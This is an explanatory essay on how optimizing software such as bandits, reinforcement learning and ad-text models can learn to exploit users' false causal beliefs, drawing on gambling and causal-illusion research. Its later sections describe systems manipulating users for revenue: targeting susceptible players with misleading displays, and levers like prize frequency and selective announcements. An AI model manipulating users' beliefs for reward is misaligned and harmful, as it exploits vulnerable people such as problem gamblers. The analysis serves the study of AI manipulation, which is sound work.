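# How optimizing systems can learn to exploit users' mistaken beliefs about cause and effect

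## Mistaken causal beliefs and systems that learn from reward

People often believe that they can influence, or see patterns in, events that depend only on chance. Many products, including games, social media feeds, advertisements and chatbots, run on software that adjusts itself to increase a measured quantity, such as minutes of play, clicks or purchases. If a false belief about cause and effect makes people play longer or spend more, the software can learn to do whatever encourages that belief, without anyone having planned it. Psychologists have studied these beliefs for decades and computer scientists know a good deal about the software, but research on the two together is newer and more limited.

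Slot machines are a simple example. On many modern machines, players can press a button to stop the spinning reels almost at once, and some try to time the press to catch a winning line. The timing makes no difference, because a random number generator picks the stopping positions when the player starts the spin, and the button only reveals them sooner (Dixon, Larche and colleagues, *Near-Misses and Stop Buttons in Slot Machine Play*, 2017). Of the 125 Ontario casino customers surveyed for that paper, 13.6% agreed that the button made wins more likely, even though machines with the button in that province carry a notice to the contrary.

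Now suppose the game runs online and the company's software can choose between two displays. In one, the reels stop as soon as the player taps the screen. In the other, they keep spinning for a second whatever the player does. The software shows each display to thousands of players, records how long they stay, and keeps the display with the longer sessions. If people stay longer with the first display because they think their taps affect the result, the company earns money from a false belief. The company's records contain only a display number and a count of minutes, so they don't show that belief.

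### The beliefs

A *mistaken causal belief* is a belief that one thing causes or predicts another when it does not, or does so far less than the person thinks. For example, someone takes a herbal remedy for a cold, recovers within the week and credits the remedy, though the cold would have passed just as fast without it. The person has misjudged the *contingency*, which is how much more likely an outcome is when a possible cause is present than when it is absent.

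An *illusion of control* is the mistaken belief that one's own actions influence an outcome. For example, a passenger in a lift presses a "close door" button that does not work. The doors close a few seconds later, as they would have anyway, and the passenger believes that pressing the button closed them. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) traces research on the idea to a 1975 paper by the psychologist Ellen Langer. Clark and Wohl give the example of a lottery customer who would rather pick six numbers than accept six from the machine.

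An *illusion of pattern* is the belief that a random sequence follows a rule that can be used to predict it. People who search old lottery draws for numbers that "go together" have this illusion. A common version is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that after a run of one outcome a different outcome is due. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, give the example of a roulette player who knows that red comes up about 47% of the time, watches five reds in a row, and then puts the chance of red on the next spin below 47%. They note that this pattern occurs reliably, but only in a subset of people.

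The *hot-hand belief* is that someone who has just succeeded is more likely to succeed again, because of luck or form. A board-game player who has thrown three sixes, for example, wants to keep throwing in the belief that the luck will hold. The name comes from basketball, where researchers still disagree about whether good shooters have real streaks, but with dice, earlier throws don't affect later ones. One person can hold both this belief and the gambler's fallacy, expecting black after a run of reds and betting more on that guess because their last few guesses won.

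Several features of games recur in research on these beliefs. A *near miss* is a loss displayed so that it looks close to a win, such as two jackpot symbols on the line and the third just off it. A *loss disguised as a win* is a payout smaller than the stake, presented with the sights and sounds of a win. A *loot box* is a purchase or reward in a video game with randomly chosen contents. These definitions describe what the player sees or buys, not whether the player forms a false belief.

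### Policies, rewards and ways of optimizing

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. It can be as simple as "always show the first display", or it can depend on the user, as in "show the first display to new players and the second to everyone else". A programmer may write the policy, or a learning procedure may derive it from data. The *reward* is the number that the procedure is designed to increase, which in the slot game is minutes of play.

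Psychologists also use the word "reward" for what a person or an animal receives. A *reward schedule* is the rule that decides when, and after which choices, a person receives a reward. The slot game involves both kinds of reward, since the player receives payouts and the software receives reward for the minutes the player spends playing.

The simplest way to optimize is *A/B testing*. A company randomly shows half its users version A and half version B and, once it has enough data, adopts the version with the better result. People usually write both versions and make the final decision. According to *Dark Patterns* (2020), an article on manipulative interfaces, a large online service typically runs dozens of these tests at once. The article quotes a former Google designer who complained about a test of 41 shades of blue.

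In an A/B test, half the users see the worse version until the test ends. *Bandit algorithms* reduce that share by shifting users during the test toward the version that is performing better. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains the name with a gambler who faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay differently. The gambler has to use some pulls to find out which machine pays best, and wants to use the rest on that machine. Computer scientists call these two activities exploration and exploitation (here, exploitation means using what one has learned, not taking advantage of anybody). *An Opportunistic Bandit Approach for User Interface Experimentation* (2020) explains that an A/B test explores first and exploits afterwards, while a bandit algorithm interleaves the two.

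In the slot game, a bandit might start by showing each display to half the players. After a few thousand sessions, it might show the leading display to 80% of new players and the other to the rest, in case the early lead was luck. A more elaborate version also observes something about each user before choosing, such as location or device. It then learns a policy that matches displays to kinds of user, rather than only learning which display does best overall.

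*Reinforcement learning* is the broader method of training by trial and error, in which actions followed by more reward become more likely. Unlike in the basic bandit problem, the system's actions can change the situations it faces later. For example, it could learn that offering a free spin after a bad evening costs a little today but brings the player back tomorrow.

Companies already use it on the public. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a language model at Meta, Facebook's owner, that rewrites advertisers' text. They began with past advertisements that differed only in their wording and noted which wording drew the higher rate of clicks. From these pairs they trained a second model to score any piece of ad text. The language model then wrote new versions, the second model scored them, and training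 pushed the language model towards whatever maximized

score − β × drift − α × length,

where *drift* measures how far the model has moved from its earlier self, and β and α set the weight of the two penalties. In a ten-week A/B test with about 35,000 American advertisers, those who had this model got a click rate 6.7% higher than those whose model had only learned to imitate good advertisements.

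### Exploitation by design and by learning

People have always been able to exploit false beliefs on purpose. *Dark Patterns* shows a shopping site whose offer remains valid after its countdown clock reaches zero, and cites a study that found deceptive clocks on 140 sites. The clock leads shoppers to believe that the price depends on buying in time, and someone had to think of this trick and write the code for it.

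*Learned exploitation* is a policy, found by optimization, that gains reward because users hold a mistaken belief. Many practical cases probably combine it with deliberate human design. For example, people invented the countdown clock, but designers can use an A/B test to find how long it should run so that shoppers hurry without panicking. In other cases, nobody needs to have intended a trick. The same article describes a hypothetical search engine that tests a smaller "Sponsored" label on its advertisements. The smaller label wins the test because clicks go up, and the team may never ask whether users have stopped noticing which results are advertisements. Newall (2018) argues likewise in *Dark nudges in gambling* that manipulative offers "need not follow from evil design", since a betting firm can try many marketing messages and see what customers respond to.

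This can happen without any intent. The display leads the player to think that tapping matters, and a player who thinks so stays longer. The software needs data only on what it displayed and how long the player stayed, not on what the player believed. Similarly, some orchids look like female bees without having any notion of what the male bee takes them for. The formula for Meta's ad model has no term for what readers believe, and would not need one to favour a misleading phrase that drew clicks. It would equally favour a clear or funny phrase that drew as many. Neither a learning system with no concept of belief nor a person who looks only at the reward can tell these cases apart.

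Not every system that could gain from a false belief will end up using it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so would raise its reward in training. It may never act on that incentive, because it has too little data or training or has settled on another policy that does well enough. The paper reserves "intent" for systems that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how their behaviour serves an objective, and adds that this use of the word makes no claim about minds and does not reduce designers' responsibility. A bandit with two displays does not plan in this way, but it can still settle on the misleading display.

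Carroll and colleagues also note that a language model may learn to manipulate by imitation, because some of the human writing it is trained on is manipulative. A chatbot could therefore give a misleading reply because of its training data, without a designer intending it or a search for reward producing it.

### Belief, habit and conditioning

A player who hits the stop button on every spin may appear to have an illusion of control without believing that the button affects the reels. If a press happened to come just before a win early in the evening, the win may simply have strengthened the pressing, as food strengthens a rat's pressing of a lever. Psychologists call this *superstitious conditioning*. In Clark and Wohl's version of the lift example, the passenger hammers on the button despite already knowing that it is disconnected.

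Chu, Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues (2018), in *Why do slot machine gamblers use stopping devices?*, tried to find out which explanation fits. They gave $40 each to 31 people who had played slot machines in the past year and had them play a real casino machine in a laboratory for twenty minutes, with the stop button optional. Afterwards, 15 players said they believed they could influence the result and mentioned the button, but they had not pressed it significantly more often than the others. Experience during the session did seem to matter. Players pressed more in the five spins after a win that had coincided with a press than in the five spins before it, while wins without a press brought no reliable change. Chu and colleagues favour conditioning, and suggest that players may make up their stated beliefs afterwards to explain their behaviour.

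That conclusion relies heavily on a small study. The believers averaged 101 presses and the rest about 50, and the difference was not significant only because individuals varied so much (p = 0.30). A larger sample might well have confirmed it. The result in favour of conditioning comes from 22 players with only a handful of the relevant wins each. A win straight after a press should also strengthen a belief that pressing works, so both accounts predict the rise. Chu and colleagues raise the possibility that players hold such beliefs during play and drop them before the questionnaire.

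Impatience is another, simpler reason to press the button. The three people who used it most played 16.6 spins a minute, compared with 10.5 for the three who never used it.

The explanations call for different remedies. If mistaken beliefs keep people playing, an honest notice should help those who take it in. If conditioning or the speed of the game keeps them playing, every player could believe the notice and still play just as much, so a regulator would do better to slow the game down.

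### What the evidence has to show

To say that a system has learned to exploit users' false beliefs is to make three claims: that a feature creates a false belief, that the belief changes users' behaviour, and that the system found the feature by itself. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

To show that the feature creates the belief, researchers have to compare people with and without the feature, or the same people before and after they use it. The 13.6% in Ontario shows that some players hold the belief, but they may have held it before they used the feature. An older experiment by Ladouceur and Sévigny, summarized by Chu and colleagues, compared the same people before and after. Regular gamblers played a machine first without a stop button and then with one. Signs of an illusion of control were negligible after the first session, but after the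 second, 87% thought there was a way to influence the symbols.

In a further experiment by the same pair, people with the button played 41 spins on average and people without it played 22. The two results together do not show that the illusion kept them playing, because the experiment did not link longer play to the belief, and the button also changes the speed of the game and the chances for conditioning. To settle the question, researchers could change the belief but keep the button, for example by convincing half the players that timing is irrelevant and watching whether they stop sooner. Clark and Wohl conclude that even after more than four decades of research on the illusion of control, relatively little is known about why and when such beliefs support excessive gambling.

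Experiments on players cannot show whether a system found the feature by itself. One has to know which options the system had, who wrote them, and what reward it worked towards. Human designers put the stop button on slot machines, so even perfect evidence of how the button affects players psychologically would not show that a system found it. Software that picks one of two finished displays has found less than software that sets the length of a countdown, and much less than a model that composes sentences nobody drafted. Meta's ad model composes such sentences, and its optimization for clicks is well documented, but one cannot tell from a click whether the reader believed anything false.

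## How people come to see control and pattern in chance events

A player of a phone game can tap a lucky charm before opening a prize box. Psychologists measure the contingency between the tap and a prize with a quantity called delta P:

ΔP = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome without action)

A value of zero means that the action makes no difference. Suppose the player opens 100 boxes, with these results:

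| | Prize | No prize |
|---|---|---|
| Taps the charm | 60 | 20 |
| Leaves it alone | 15 | 5 |

Delta P is 60/80 − 15/20 = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so the charm is useless. But the player can remember tapping and winning 60 times, and could learn that the prizes would have come anyway only from the 20 boxes opened without a tap. In *Illusions of causality*, a review of some twenty years of their own experiments, Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) report that people tend to give cases where the action and the outcome occur together more weight than the other three cells of the table.

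If only a quarter of the boxes hold prizes, 80 taps bring 20 prizes, and the 20 boxes without a tap bring 5. Delta P is still zero (20/80 − 5/20), but the player has only 20 coincidences of tap and prize to remember. In the generous version, a player who taps 20 times out of 100 would see 15 coincidences. People who judged by delta P would rate the charm the same in every case, while people who judged by coincidences would trust it most when prizes were frequent and they tapped a lot.

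### Frequent outcomes and frequent actions

In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students press or not press a button and watch whether a green light came on. When the button had no effect, students thought they had more control if the light came on often than if it came on rarely, as *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* (2019) recounts. Other researchers have since reproduced this in many forms. *Causal illusions in the classroom* (2020) mentions a version in which people saw one case a day for 24 days.

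Alloy and Abramson became better known for another result, that depressed students judged their lack of control accurately, but it has held up less well. Dev and colleagues could not reproduce it in 2022, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, though Alloy objected in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* that they had repeated only the least robust of the four original experiments. Matute and colleagues suggest that, where depressed people do judge more accurately, part of the reason is that they press the button less often and so see fewer coincidences.

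In *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2024) varied how often patients took a drug and how often they recovered, using the same 85 participants throughout. The participants imagined that they were doctors, watched a series of 40 patients with an invented illness, and then rated the drug from 0 (not effective at all) to 100 (perfectly effective). The drug never made any difference to recovery. When half the patients took it, the average rating was 44 if 80% of all patients recovered and 19 if only 20% did. When half the patients recovered, the average rating was 43 if 80% of patients took the drug and 31 if 20% did.

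The frequency of recovery made a difference of 1.49 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers spread, and the frequency of treatment made a difference of 0.54. Two further experiments gave 1.17 and 0.62. The effect of treatment frequency was less reliable, and was not significant among people who saw that comparison in their second session.

The ratings probably exaggerate the belief, because on a scale that starts at zero, someone who is guessing can only err upwards. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (2023) warns against taking such ratings at face value. But everyone used the same scale, so guessing alone does not explain why ratings rose with the number of recoveries.

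Shankar and colleagues decided which patients took the drug. In ordinary life people decide for themselves whether to act, and someone who badly wants an outcome tends to act at every chance. Matute and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants could give a useless drug to one patient after another. For half of the participants, the drug always caused side effects. Those whose patients had no side effects gave the drug more often and believed more strongly that it worked. Using a treatment often thus strengthens people's belief that it works, and that belief leads them to keep using it.

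The illusion does not seem to depend on pride in the result. In another of the group's experiments, some participants gave the drug while others watched an identical sequence of treatments and recoveries, and both groups overestimated the drug's effect about equally. So the same arithmetic can lead a spectator to see a pattern that isn't there. A player who mostly plays in the evening and wins fairly often will collect many evening wins, and may conclude that evenings are lucky.

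People with gambling problems seem especially prone to these errors. In *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* (2013), 49 gamblers rated a useless medicine 71 on average, while 51 other people rated it 57. Across both groups, people who gave the medicine more often also tended to rate it higher (a correlation of 0.42). The experiment does not show whether gambling taught the gamblers to see control or whether people who readily see control are drawn to gambling.

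Some evidence suggests that believing one has control affects behaviour. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* (2020), people who had seen a light bulb come on more often felt more control over it, and those who felt more control persisted longer at a later task with diminishing rewards. The experimenters varied how often the bulb lit, not the belief itself, so frequent success may also have encouraged people in some other way.

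### How a simple learning rule produces the illusion

A mistaken causal belief does not require any complicated reasoning. Matute and colleagues reproduced the main findings with the *Rescorla–Wagner rule*, a formula that psychologists use to describe learning in humans and other animals. It gives each possible cause a strength, starting at zero, and corrects the strengths after every round:

change in strength = learning rate × (what happened − what was predicted)

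The outcome is 1 if the player wins a prize and 0 otherwise. The prediction is the sum of the strengths of all causes present in that round. In the phone game, the causes are the tap and the background, meaning everything about the game that stays the same whether or not the player taps. The settings Matute and colleagues used give learning rates of 0.24 for the action (here, the tap) and 0.08 for the background.

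Suppose the player taps the charm and wins in the first round. The prediction is 0 and the error is 1, so the tap's strength rises to 0.24 and the background's to 0.08. In the second round the player taps and wins again. The prediction is now 0.32 and the error is 0.68, so the strengths rise to 0.40 and 0.13. In the third round the player wins without tapping. Only the background is present, so only its strength changes, rising to 0.20.

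Rounds like the third are what eventually destroy the illusion. They push the background towards 0.75, the true rate of prizes. Once it gets close, the background and the tap together predict too many prizes, and the errors in later rounds bring the tap back down. With the same learning rates, the average strength of the tap develops like this:

| | After 10 rounds | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
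| Taps in 80% of rounds, wins 75% | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Taps in 80% of rounds, wins 25% | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Taps in 50% of rounds, wins 75% | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Taps in every round, wins 75% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The charm is useless, so the right figure is always zero. The figures in the first three rows rise quickly and then decline, though the decline is slower for the player who rarely holds back. People also improve with practice. James, O'Malley and Tunney (2016), in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, asked participants to judge a useless drug after every ten patients. The participants' judgements became more accurate over the task, but they still overrated the drug.

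In the last row the illusion never fades. A player who taps every time tests only the favoured hypothesis, that tapping brings prizes, and never finds out whether prizes would come anyway. Since the tap and the background always occur together, no result can separate their effects. Matute and colleagues give the example of a tribe that dances for rain whenever the land is dry, and so never sees how often rain comes without a dance.

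The false belief can also make it harder to learn a true one. Matute and colleagues led some participants to believe strongly that a useless drug worked, then showed all participants patients who took that drug together with an effective one. Those with the strong false belief rated the effective drug as less effective than the other participants did. The learning rule predicts this because when one cause already has high strength, little prediction error remains, so a new cause gains little strength.

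The rule does not fit people's responses perfectly. At these learning rates, it predicts nearly equal effects for the two comparisons Shankar and colleagues made, but people responded much more to the frequency of recovery. It also doesn't explain the gambler's fallacy, because under the rule a run of reds raises the expectation of another red. Some researchers doubt that the error arises during learning. They think people take in all the cases correctly but give too much weight to the coincidences when asked for a judgement.

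### Langer's lotteries and later doubts

Ellen Langer's 1975 experiments started from the idea that people confuse chance with skill when a game of chance has features that usually go with skill: choice, familiarity, involvement and competition.

In the best-known experiment, which Clark and Wohl summarize, office workers bought a one-dollar lottery ticket with a picture of a football player on it. Twenty-seven of them chose their ticket, and Langer gave the other 26 a ticket that matched one of those choices. Just before the draw, she asked what they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. To vary familiarity, Langer used tickets with letters or with unfamiliar symbols.

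To vary people's involvement, she revealed the three numbers on a ticket either one at a time over several days or all at once. She then offered to swap the ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of the people who had received their numbers day by day, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of those who had received them all at once. The day-by-day group was also more confident of winning.

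Researchers have had trouble replicating some of these findings. Kühberger and colleagues ran four experiments in 1995 to replicate Langer's effect and a related one, and reported that "none of them was successful", as quoted in a statistics blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015). Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*, point out that a high selling price doesn't necessarily reflect a belief about the odds. The office workers may have liked the player they picked, or dreaded selling a ticket that then won.

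Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from one to six. Those who chose their number and those assigned one at random both bet an average of 21 cents. The researchers found no effect of choice in the first nine experiments, seven with lotteries and two with chocolates.

In some of the later studies, people who had chosen did rate their chances higher. Klusowski and colleagues explain this with an example. Suppose there are three lottery tickets, and a few people believe, despite what they have heard, that the middle one is luckier. If these people can choose, they take the middle ticket and say that it is likely to win. If they receive a ticket at random, most of them get a different one and don't say this. The choosers will then look more optimistic on average, even though choosing did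 not change anyone's beliefs.

Clark and Wohl accept the result but think it less damaging than it looks. Lottery players who pick a child's birthday also hold the belief before they choose, and choice may be only one of several things that strengthen a feeling that the game involves more than chance. Klusowski and colleagues also tested choice but not Langer's other three features. Most of their participants chose once and saw no run of results, so they had no coincidences to learn from. Their findings are strong evidence against the idea that choosing is enough to create a feeling of control, but they hardly weaken the case made by the experiments with drugs and lights.

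### Passive superstition

If some people believe that one box is luckier before they have done anything, their own actions can't have produced the belief. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) examines *passive superstition*, the belief that fate, the stars or lucky numbers bring about events without any action by the believer. Thinking that today's horoscope favours a throw of the dice is passive superstition, unlike thinking that blowing on the dice will help, which is an illusion of control.

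Monson and colleagues told 3,064 Americans that a dollar had been placed at random in one of three boxes, each equally likely to contain it. One group chose a box and then estimated the chances for all three. A second group received a box at random before estimating, and a third estimated before any box was chosen or assigned. Anyone who put a box's chance outside the range of 33% to 34% counted as holding an irrational belief. This applied to 22.0% of those who chose a box, 22.2% of those who received one and 20.7% of those who estimated beforehand. In the comparison between choosing and receiving a box, the data were 50 times as likely if choosing made no difference as if it made one.

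Superstition predicted who gave uneven estimates. Participants rated their agreement with eleven statements such as "The number '13' is unlucky", and each additional point on the scale went with 9% higher odds of uneven estimates, so a ten-point difference would more than double the odds. Among the gamblers, those with more severe gambling problems were also more likely to give uneven estimates, but people who gambled without problems were less likely to do so than people who didn't gamble.

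These are correlations, and a single guess about three boxes is very different from an evening at a slot machine. Superstition also conflicts less with the learning account than the paper's title suggests, because some of it may come from coincidences that people, or those who taught them, noticed long ago. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (2024) cites studies in which people who formed stronger illusions in a laboratory task also held more superstitious beliefs.

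The two accounts have different implications for game designers. A menu of lucky numbers may give believers something to act on but do little to persuade sceptics, whereas frequent small wins could persuade people who started with no belief.

### What reduces the illusion

Offering people money for the right answer does not seem to make their causal judgments more accurate. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, had people treat 30 imaginary patients, whose recovery rate was 70% with or without the drug. Some participants could earn up to £2 for rating the drug's effectiveness accurately, on top of £1 for taking part. In one experiment they learned of the bonus just before giving the rating, and in another before seeing the first patient. Neither version had a detectable effect, and the data moderately favoured no effect. Participants apparently thought they were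 already judging correctly.

Instructions on how to judge the drug worked better. In a further experiment with 200 people, Vinas and colleagues told half of them to find out whether the drug was effective, warned them of the usual mistake, and explained that they should compare recoveries with and without treatment. The others aimed to cure as many patients as possible. The instructions lowered ratings of the drug by about 0.4 standard deviations. People who received them also gave the drug less often, which seems to be the main reason their ratings improved. The difference was clear only among people with a plentiful supply of the drug. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (2024) also reports a partial remedy.

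By this measure, the instructions had a much weaker effect than frequent success. In experiments by Shankar and colleagues, raising the recovery rate from 20% to 80% moved ratings by 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations, three or four times as much as the instructions did. The ratio is rough because the designs differ, but a brief explanation is unlikely to cancel the effect of very frequent success.

More abstract information may not help. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* (2025) found no reduction in mistaken causal beliefs after people learned that chance had decided who received treatment. The paper suggests that people take other causes into account when they can see them during the task or have a specific, plausible one in mind. A player might therefore learn more from "this box would have contained the same prize without the tap" than from a general statement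 that results are random.

Matute and colleagues describe a study in which researchers let adolescents try a piece of ordinary ferrite that supposedly improved their physical and mental abilities, then revealed the trick and taught them how a proper test would have worked. In a later task involving a drug, these students gave the drug less often and believed less in its effectiveness than students who hadn't had the lesson.

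The advice to act less doesn't apply when an action seems to cause something unpleasant, because people already avoid the action. Someone who never sits in row 13 can't discover that it is harmless, so Matute and colleagues recommend sitting there more often.

### What a system could adjust

The experiments identify four things that software could change without giving the player any actual influence: how often outcomes occur, when they occur, what opportunities the player has to act, and which results are displayed.

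More frequent outcomes strengthen the belief, and the designer partly decides what counts as an outcome. Clark and Wohl note that playing more lines at once on a slot machine brings more frequent small wins without changing the overall rate of return. But the frequency that best supports the belief may not be the one that keeps people playing through losses. James and colleagues had 122 people play a simulated slot machine that paid out in either 70% or 30% of rounds. Players with the 70% machine gambled more often while it was paying out, but players with the 30% machine kept gambling for longer once the payouts stopped completely.

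A result looks more like the effect of an action when it follows closely, so a system could shorten the delay between a tap and a prize. It could also change the pause between rounds. James and colleagues compared pauses of three and ten seconds. On the machine that paid out less, the longer pause led to more gambling after the wins had stopped. The length of the pause had no effect on how much control the same people saw in a later drug task. This is a reason not to attribute all persistent gambling to false beliefs.

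A system can encourage action by making it free, easy and constantly available. In the first two experiments by Vinas and colleagues, participants who thought they had plenty of the drug used more of it and rated it as more effective than those who thought it was scarce. If a game offered a free lucky charm before every box, players would open few boxes without using it.

Finally, a system can select which results people see. Matute and colleagues observe that advertisements for miracle cures show customers who took the product and recovered, but leave out people who recovered without it. A game could do the same using only true announcements if it announced every prize that followed a tap but not those that came without one.

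## Why a system that maximizes reward would learn to use these beliefs

Software that controls when prizes come and what players see has an incentive to support a false belief if doing so raises its reward. What the system displays changes what the player believes, which changes how the player behaves, and the system's reward depends on that behaviour.

### A false belief in mathematical form

Computer scientists describe a game by its *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next situation after each possible action. A player rarely knows this function, so they act on what they believe it to be. A player under an illusion of control believes that their action changes the probability of a result when it does not.

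Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases to see how well a robot could work out what they wanted. To represent the illusion of control, they replaced each true probability with

believed probability = (true probability)^n ÷ (sum of the true probabilities of all outcomes, each raised to the power n)

When n is greater than 1, likely outcomes seem even more likely, and when n is very large, nothing seems to happen by chance. If a box holds a prize 75% of the time and n = 2, the player believes that the figure is 0.75² ÷ (0.75² + 0.25²), or 90%. But the true probability is the same whether or not the player taps the lucky charm, so the believed probability is too, and the believed contingency between tap and prize is still zero. The formula therefore describes someone who underestimates luck in general, but it leaves out the credit that players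 give to their own actions.

To include that credit, one can mix the true game with an imaginary one in which a tap always brings a prize:

believed chance of a prize after a tap = (1 − w) × true chance + w

Without a tap, the player believes the true chance. The weight w runs from 0 (no illusion) to 1 (complete control).

In a hypothetical game, a round costs 20 cents and brings a 60-cent prize a quarter of the time, so players get back 15 cents on average and the company earns 5. A player with w = 0.2 believes the chance of winning after a tap is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.40, and therefore expects to get back 24 cents a round, a gain of 4 cents. Someone without the illusion may still play for fun, but the believer has an additional reason to continue.

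### Belief as part of the system's environment

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) built such a system for a robot arm that people steer with hand gestures. People start with a wrong idea of how the arm responds and correct it by watching the arm move. Tian and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings of these sessions to predict how a person's idea changes with each observation. When planning its movements, the robot then treated the person's idea as part of the situation, along with the arm's position.

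The robot's reward rose as the person's idea of how the arm moved approached the truth. The robot learned to exaggerate the arm's built-in drift at first, and the ten participants steered better with this teaching than without it. But the method would work with other rewards. In simulations, Tian and colleagues rewarded the robot only for getting a task done with little intervention. It still acted early on to change the simulated person's goal, because this saved effort later. If the reward were revenue, a system using the same method would learn to encourage whichever belief brought in the most money.

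Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) generalize this argument in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by modeling a user whose "cognitive state", including beliefs, preferences and emotions, can change in response to the system's actions. A recommender rewarded for each click earns that reward whatever state the user is in, so it can gain by moving users into a state in which they click more.

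### How a bandit finds the misleading display

Tian's robot had an explicit model of the person's beliefs. A bandit algorithm can reach a similar result without one.

In the invented game, believers continue after each round with probability 0.95 and other players with probability 0.90. Believers therefore play an average of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 rounds, and other players 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10. At 5 cents a round, a believer brings in $1.00 on average and any other player $0.50. The company has two displays, an honest one that creates no believers and a misleading one that turns 40% of players into believers.

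| | Believers | Average rounds | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest display | 0% | 10 | $0.50 |
| Misleading display | 40% | 14 | $0.70 |

The last figure is 0.4 × $1.00 + 0.6 × $0.50. A bandit that maximizes revenue will come to favour the misleading display, even though it stores only a running average of revenue for each display.

Individual sessions vary a lot, so the bandit needs enough players to tell the averages apart. A simple A/B test with the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) would need about 160 players per display. If the misleading display convinced only 4% of players, the test would need about 9,600 per display. A large online game could have that many players in a day, while a small one might never detect the difference.

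### Personalization

Now suppose only one player in ten is susceptible. The misleading display convinces 80% of them, and the susceptible players are then worth $0.90 each on average. The other nine in ten see through it, get annoyed and leave after eight rounds, so they are worth $0.40 each. Showing the misleading display to everyone would earn 0.1 × $0.90 + 0.9 × $0.40 = $0.45 per player, less than the $0.50 from the honest one. A bandit that must choose one display for everyone would reject the misleading one.

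A bandit that observes something about each player can do better. Perhaps susceptible players tap faster, or play at the same hour every night. If the system can recognize them, it can show the misleading display only to them and earn 0.1 × $0.90 + 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.54. Personalization can make a trick profitable even if using it on everyone would lose money. It also concentrates the harm on the susceptible tenth, which might include many people with gambling problems, who seem especially prone to such illusions.

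### How far ahead the system looks

So far the bandit has counted revenue from only one session. Suppose that players with the honest display come back for five sessions on average, while players with the misleading display, some of whom discover the trick, come back for three. If every session earns the same as the first, the honest display earns $2.50 per player across all sessions and the misleading one earns $2.10. A system that maximizes revenue per session still chooses the misleading display, but one that maximizes revenue across all sessions chooses the honest one. Carroll and colleagues describe the same pattern in clickbait, which gains a click now but loses trust later. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

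But looking further ahead can also make manipulation worthwhile. Suppose the company could give each new player 30 cents' worth of extra prizes in the first session, and this created enough believers to raise the revenue from every later session from 50 to 70 cents. The first session would earn only 20 cents. After two sessions, the company would have earned $0.90, compared with $1.00 without the extra prizes. After three, it would have earned $1.60 instead of $1.50. The extra prizes would therefore be worth giving only if the system maximizes revenue over at least three sessions.

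Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a simplified model in which the user has two possible states of mind, the change from one to the other is permanent, and nothing happens by chance. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after changing the user than it ever could without doing so, changing the user is the best policy once the horizon is long enough. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

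Keeping a system short-sighted can also be difficult. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a small game in which a learner can cooperate or defect at each step. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it one point at the next step. Learners trained only on immediate reward should always defect, and with basic training they almost always did. Then the researchers trained many learners side by side, still on immediate reward, and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large groups trained this way often learned to cooperate, because learners that gave up reward now and collected more later were more likely to be copied.

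Something similar could happen if a company trains its software to maximize revenue per session, but its managers keep whichever version earned the most over the quarter. Their choice would favour versions that happen to build up profitable beliefs in users over several weeks, even though the reward in training didn't include revenue from later sessions.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from the effects of its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the small game but failed in their simulated recommender. Moving the learners would not help against a belief that forms and increases reward within one session.

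### When the system does not learn to exploit the belief

A system can have an incentive without acting on it, as described in the first section. Krueger and colleagues define a stage in between, in which an incentive is *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance given enough capacity and training. The misleading display has a 20-cent advantage, but several conditions must hold before a system exploits it.

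A system can learn to mislead users only if a misleading action is available to it. A bandit algorithm that chooses between two honest displays can't show a misleading one. A language model that writes its own messages has far more options, including misleading ones.

The system also has to try the action often enough, and the difference in reward has to be large enough to detect despite the noise. A bandit algorithm with fifty displays and few players will settle on one partly by luck. An honest display may also earn more than the misleading one, for example because it makes the game more fun, in which case the algorithm tends to choose the honest display.

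Most importantly, the belief has to raise the reward, and not every mistaken belief does. If a system maximizes play, the gambler's fallacy can raise its reward by keeping people playing after a run of losses, because a win seems due. But it can also lower the reward by leading people to stop after a run of wins, because a loss seems due.

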